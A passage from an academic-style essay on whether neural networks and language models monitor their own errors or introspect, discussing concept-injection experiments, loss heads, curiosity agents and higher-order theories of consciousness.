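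Comșa and Shanahan cite a definition of introspection by Kammerer and Frankish, which requires a system to represent its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Xie's added-on modules would fail this test because the agent ignored them. Song and colleagues require an advantage over outside observers, and language models have shown only a small one, mainly on factual questions.

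These standards don't all favour the same designs. Pasquali and colleagues preferred the comparator because it lies outside the chain that produces the answer. But it compares an input with an output, which an observer with access to both could also do. The network that reads hidden activations fits Lindsey's requirement of an internal path better, although Pasquali and colleagues thought it inferior.

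### Planting a concept in a language model

Lindsey tested whether language models notice changes made to their activations. He found a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations when a user asked it to talk about dust, then subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and added the pattern to its activations while asking whether it detected one. Ferrando and colleagues had added the unknown-name direction in Gemma in much the same way.

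A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it had detected something, and identified the concept. It also had to report the detection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is for the best layer and strength of injection, and choosing the best of many settings tends to exaggerate a result. But lucky guessing cannot explain it, because the model had to name the right concept.

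Other controls made simpler explanations less likely. The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they had not simply made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. They might also have made the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust would be one way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported the injected concept in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

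In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its words without producing an accurate report. When Lindsey didn't explain injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants reported detecting injections no more often than they gave false alarms. Vivid details in some reports, such as a thought that felt "artificially placed", may be made up.

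These experiments are the clearest evidence that an internal state can cause an accurate report by an internal route. They are only indirect evidence that the model represents the state as its own, as Lindsey acknowledges. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so its success rate is a poor guide to current models.

Noticing a planted concept is also different from noticing a mistake. In an experiment closer to error monitoring, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations just before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to check an output against its own earlier activations, much as the comparators in the betting networks check an output against an input.

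Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, found a similar check in much simpler agents that had no training on human language. Two agents had to coordinate, and each could observe only its own state, so they learned to exchange messages using seven symbols. Each agent received an echo of the message it had sent. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the intended message, without a module designed for this. The environment supplied the echo, and the ability did not develop without it. To test whether the agents used the echo as feedback on their own messages, Wu and Xiao included a control in which the echo came from a different episode.

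### Five designs compared

Introspection is about internal states. A loss is not an internal state, because it depends on both the network's answer and the truth, which is usually outside the network. Someone who says "I'll probably get this wrong" is making a forecast, which may or may not be based on a feeling of uncertainty. The table therefore shows, for each design, whether the signal is based on a current state of the network whose errors it predicts, and whether it represents that state.

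| Design | Accurate? | Does the current state cause it? | Independent of the network's outputs? | Does it represent the state itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss head | Fairly, on familiar kinds of data | Yes | Yes, if it reads hidden activations | Doubtful; it represents expected loss |
| Agent's self-model | Fairly, for recent experience | No, only past errors do | No, it learns from recorded errors | Doubtful; it represents expected loss |
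| Value estimate of curiosity | Often out of date | No, only past rewards do | No, it learns from rewards for errors | No, it represents future reward |
| Probe fitted from outside | Moderately | Yes | Yes, if it reads before the answer | Not within the network |
| Stated confidence | Often poor without training | Partly shown | Unclear; the model can reread its answer | Unknown |

The loss head does well on the second and third standards because it is connected to the main network's activations, but this connection does not guarantee that it depends on the right state. It might use the activations only to recognise blurred photographs. An engineer could check this with a method like concept injection, by altering the activations so that the main head makes a mistake on a clear photograph. If the loss head only recognises blur, the predicted loss would not rise.

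Haber's self-model performs worse because it receives images and actions but none of the world model's activations. Damage to the world model would not change the self-model's forecast until the self-model had trained on new errors. The self-model in the TERRA rover reads an encoded history that it shares with the world model, so damage to that shared part could change its forecast immediately.

A value estimate of curiosity is even less direct, because it combines the predictor's errors over many future steps with assumptions about where the agent will go. An agent could have an accurate estimate of zero either because its predictor has learned everything nearby or because its policy keeps it in a familiar room.

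A probe can perform exactly the same calculation as a loss head, but its output goes to a researcher and does not affect the network. If an engineer connects the probe to a rule that makes the program refuse questions when the predicted error is high, the larger system monitors itself, although the network has not changed. Claims about self-monitoring therefore have to specify which system they are about.

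Stated confidence is the only design in the table that produces a report in words, and also the hardest to judge. In Damani's experiments, training brought stated confidence close to the actual success rate on familiar tasks, but the model wrote its reasoning and answer first and could base its confidence on that text. Interventions on activations, such as Ferrando's, provide some evidence that a model's reports draw on its internal states, but they only slightly changed what the model reported about its own knowledge.

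### The boiler that reports its own faults

Self-monitoring can be treated as a matter of degree. A signal that only correlates with a system's errors is very weak self-monitoring. It is stronger if the signal changes when the system's own performance changes, stronger still if it tracks what the system doesn't know rather than all its errors, and even stronger if the system uses it. Researchers can test each feature separately without first agreeing on where self-monitoring begins. Lindsey's account of introspection also allows for degrees, since a model may be able to report some of its states but not others.

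One objection is that if a loss head counts as self-monitoring, almost any machine seems to count too. A boiler can detect that its temperature sensor has failed and display a fault code. The code is accurate, the fault causes it, and the boiler detects the fault through its own wiring, without measuring how warm the house is. Cleeremans (2011) describes a similar machine, a "talking thermostat" that constantly reports the temperature and its own decisions. He thinks it would certainly not be conscious, because the reporting is just another process added to a switch.

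Part of the reply is that a fault code usually describes a component, such as a broken wire, and not a representation. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that a definition of introspection could exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron. But these points don't exclude every simple machine. A boiler with two thermometers could display a warning when they disagree. The warning would have higher-order content, because it would mean that the boiler's temperature reading is unreliable. An ensemble of networks estimates its ignorance in much the same way.

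The networks also differ from the boiler in that they learn. An engineer decides in advance which disagreement should trigger the boiler's warning, whereas Pasquali's betting network learned how to use its comparators and applied what it had learned to new material. A head such as Kadavath's can produce different estimates for thousands of questions that no engineer has examined. These are differences in range and flexibility, though, and a more sophisticated boiler could have some of both.

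The best response is to accept that the boiler with two thermometers monitors itself to a very small degree. This sounds odd only if self-monitoring implies a mind, and the graded notion doesn't imply one. The objection is much stronger against calling such systems introspective, because even the ordinary fault code would qualify if accuracy and a causal link were enough for introspection. Lindsey's requirement that a system represent the state itself is meant to exclude such cases, but none of the designs in the table clearly meets it.

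### Why this does not settle consciousness

Higher-order theories of consciousness give metacognition a central role. According to *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*, they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is aware of being in it, which requires a higher-order representation of that state. A driver who is thinking about something else can respond to the road without being conscious of it.

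Even these theories don't imply that a network with an error predictor is conscious, because they differ on what the higher-order representation must contain. Peters and Azimi Asrari compare three versions. The first requires an assessment of the strength of the first-order signal. The second also requires a judgement of whether the signal comes from the world or from the system itself, and the third adds the content of the perception. A head that outputs only an expected loss probably wouldn't meet the second or third requirement, and it may not meet the first, because error is not the same as signal strength.

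Timmermans and colleagues describe other theories, in which a representation becomes conscious by being strong, stable or widely available in the brain, and metacognition is one of the results rather than the cause. On that view, adding an error predictor to a network would not make the network's states conscious.

Even in people, betting well does not prove awareness. In the card game, players found out after each bet whether their card had won. Pasquali and colleagues point out that players could use this feedback to improve their bets without being aware of what they had learned. They do not claim that their networks are conscious "in any sense", and they assume that a simple second-order representation is itself unconscious.

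Cleeremans adds that a conscious system must care about its states, with preferences that develop through learning. Error prediction doesn't address this condition. Curious agents have something loosely similar, since their reward depends on their own errors. But in Haber's agents, the designers fixed the preference for high loss in advance, and the agents learned only which actions would satisfy it.

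Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, connect error signals to consciousness most directly. They propose that the brain contains many pairs of models, in which one model infers causes from sensory data and the other predicts the data from the causes. A pair's "responsibility signal" is high when its two models agree and its predictions of reward are accurate. This signal determines which pairs the brain uses and trains. They suggest that consciousness depends on the signal's entropy across all the pairs, which measures how evenly responsibility is spread.

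An engineer could calculate that entropy in a small program. Whether the program would be conscious depends on whether the theory is true, and its success at predicting its own errors would not help decide that.
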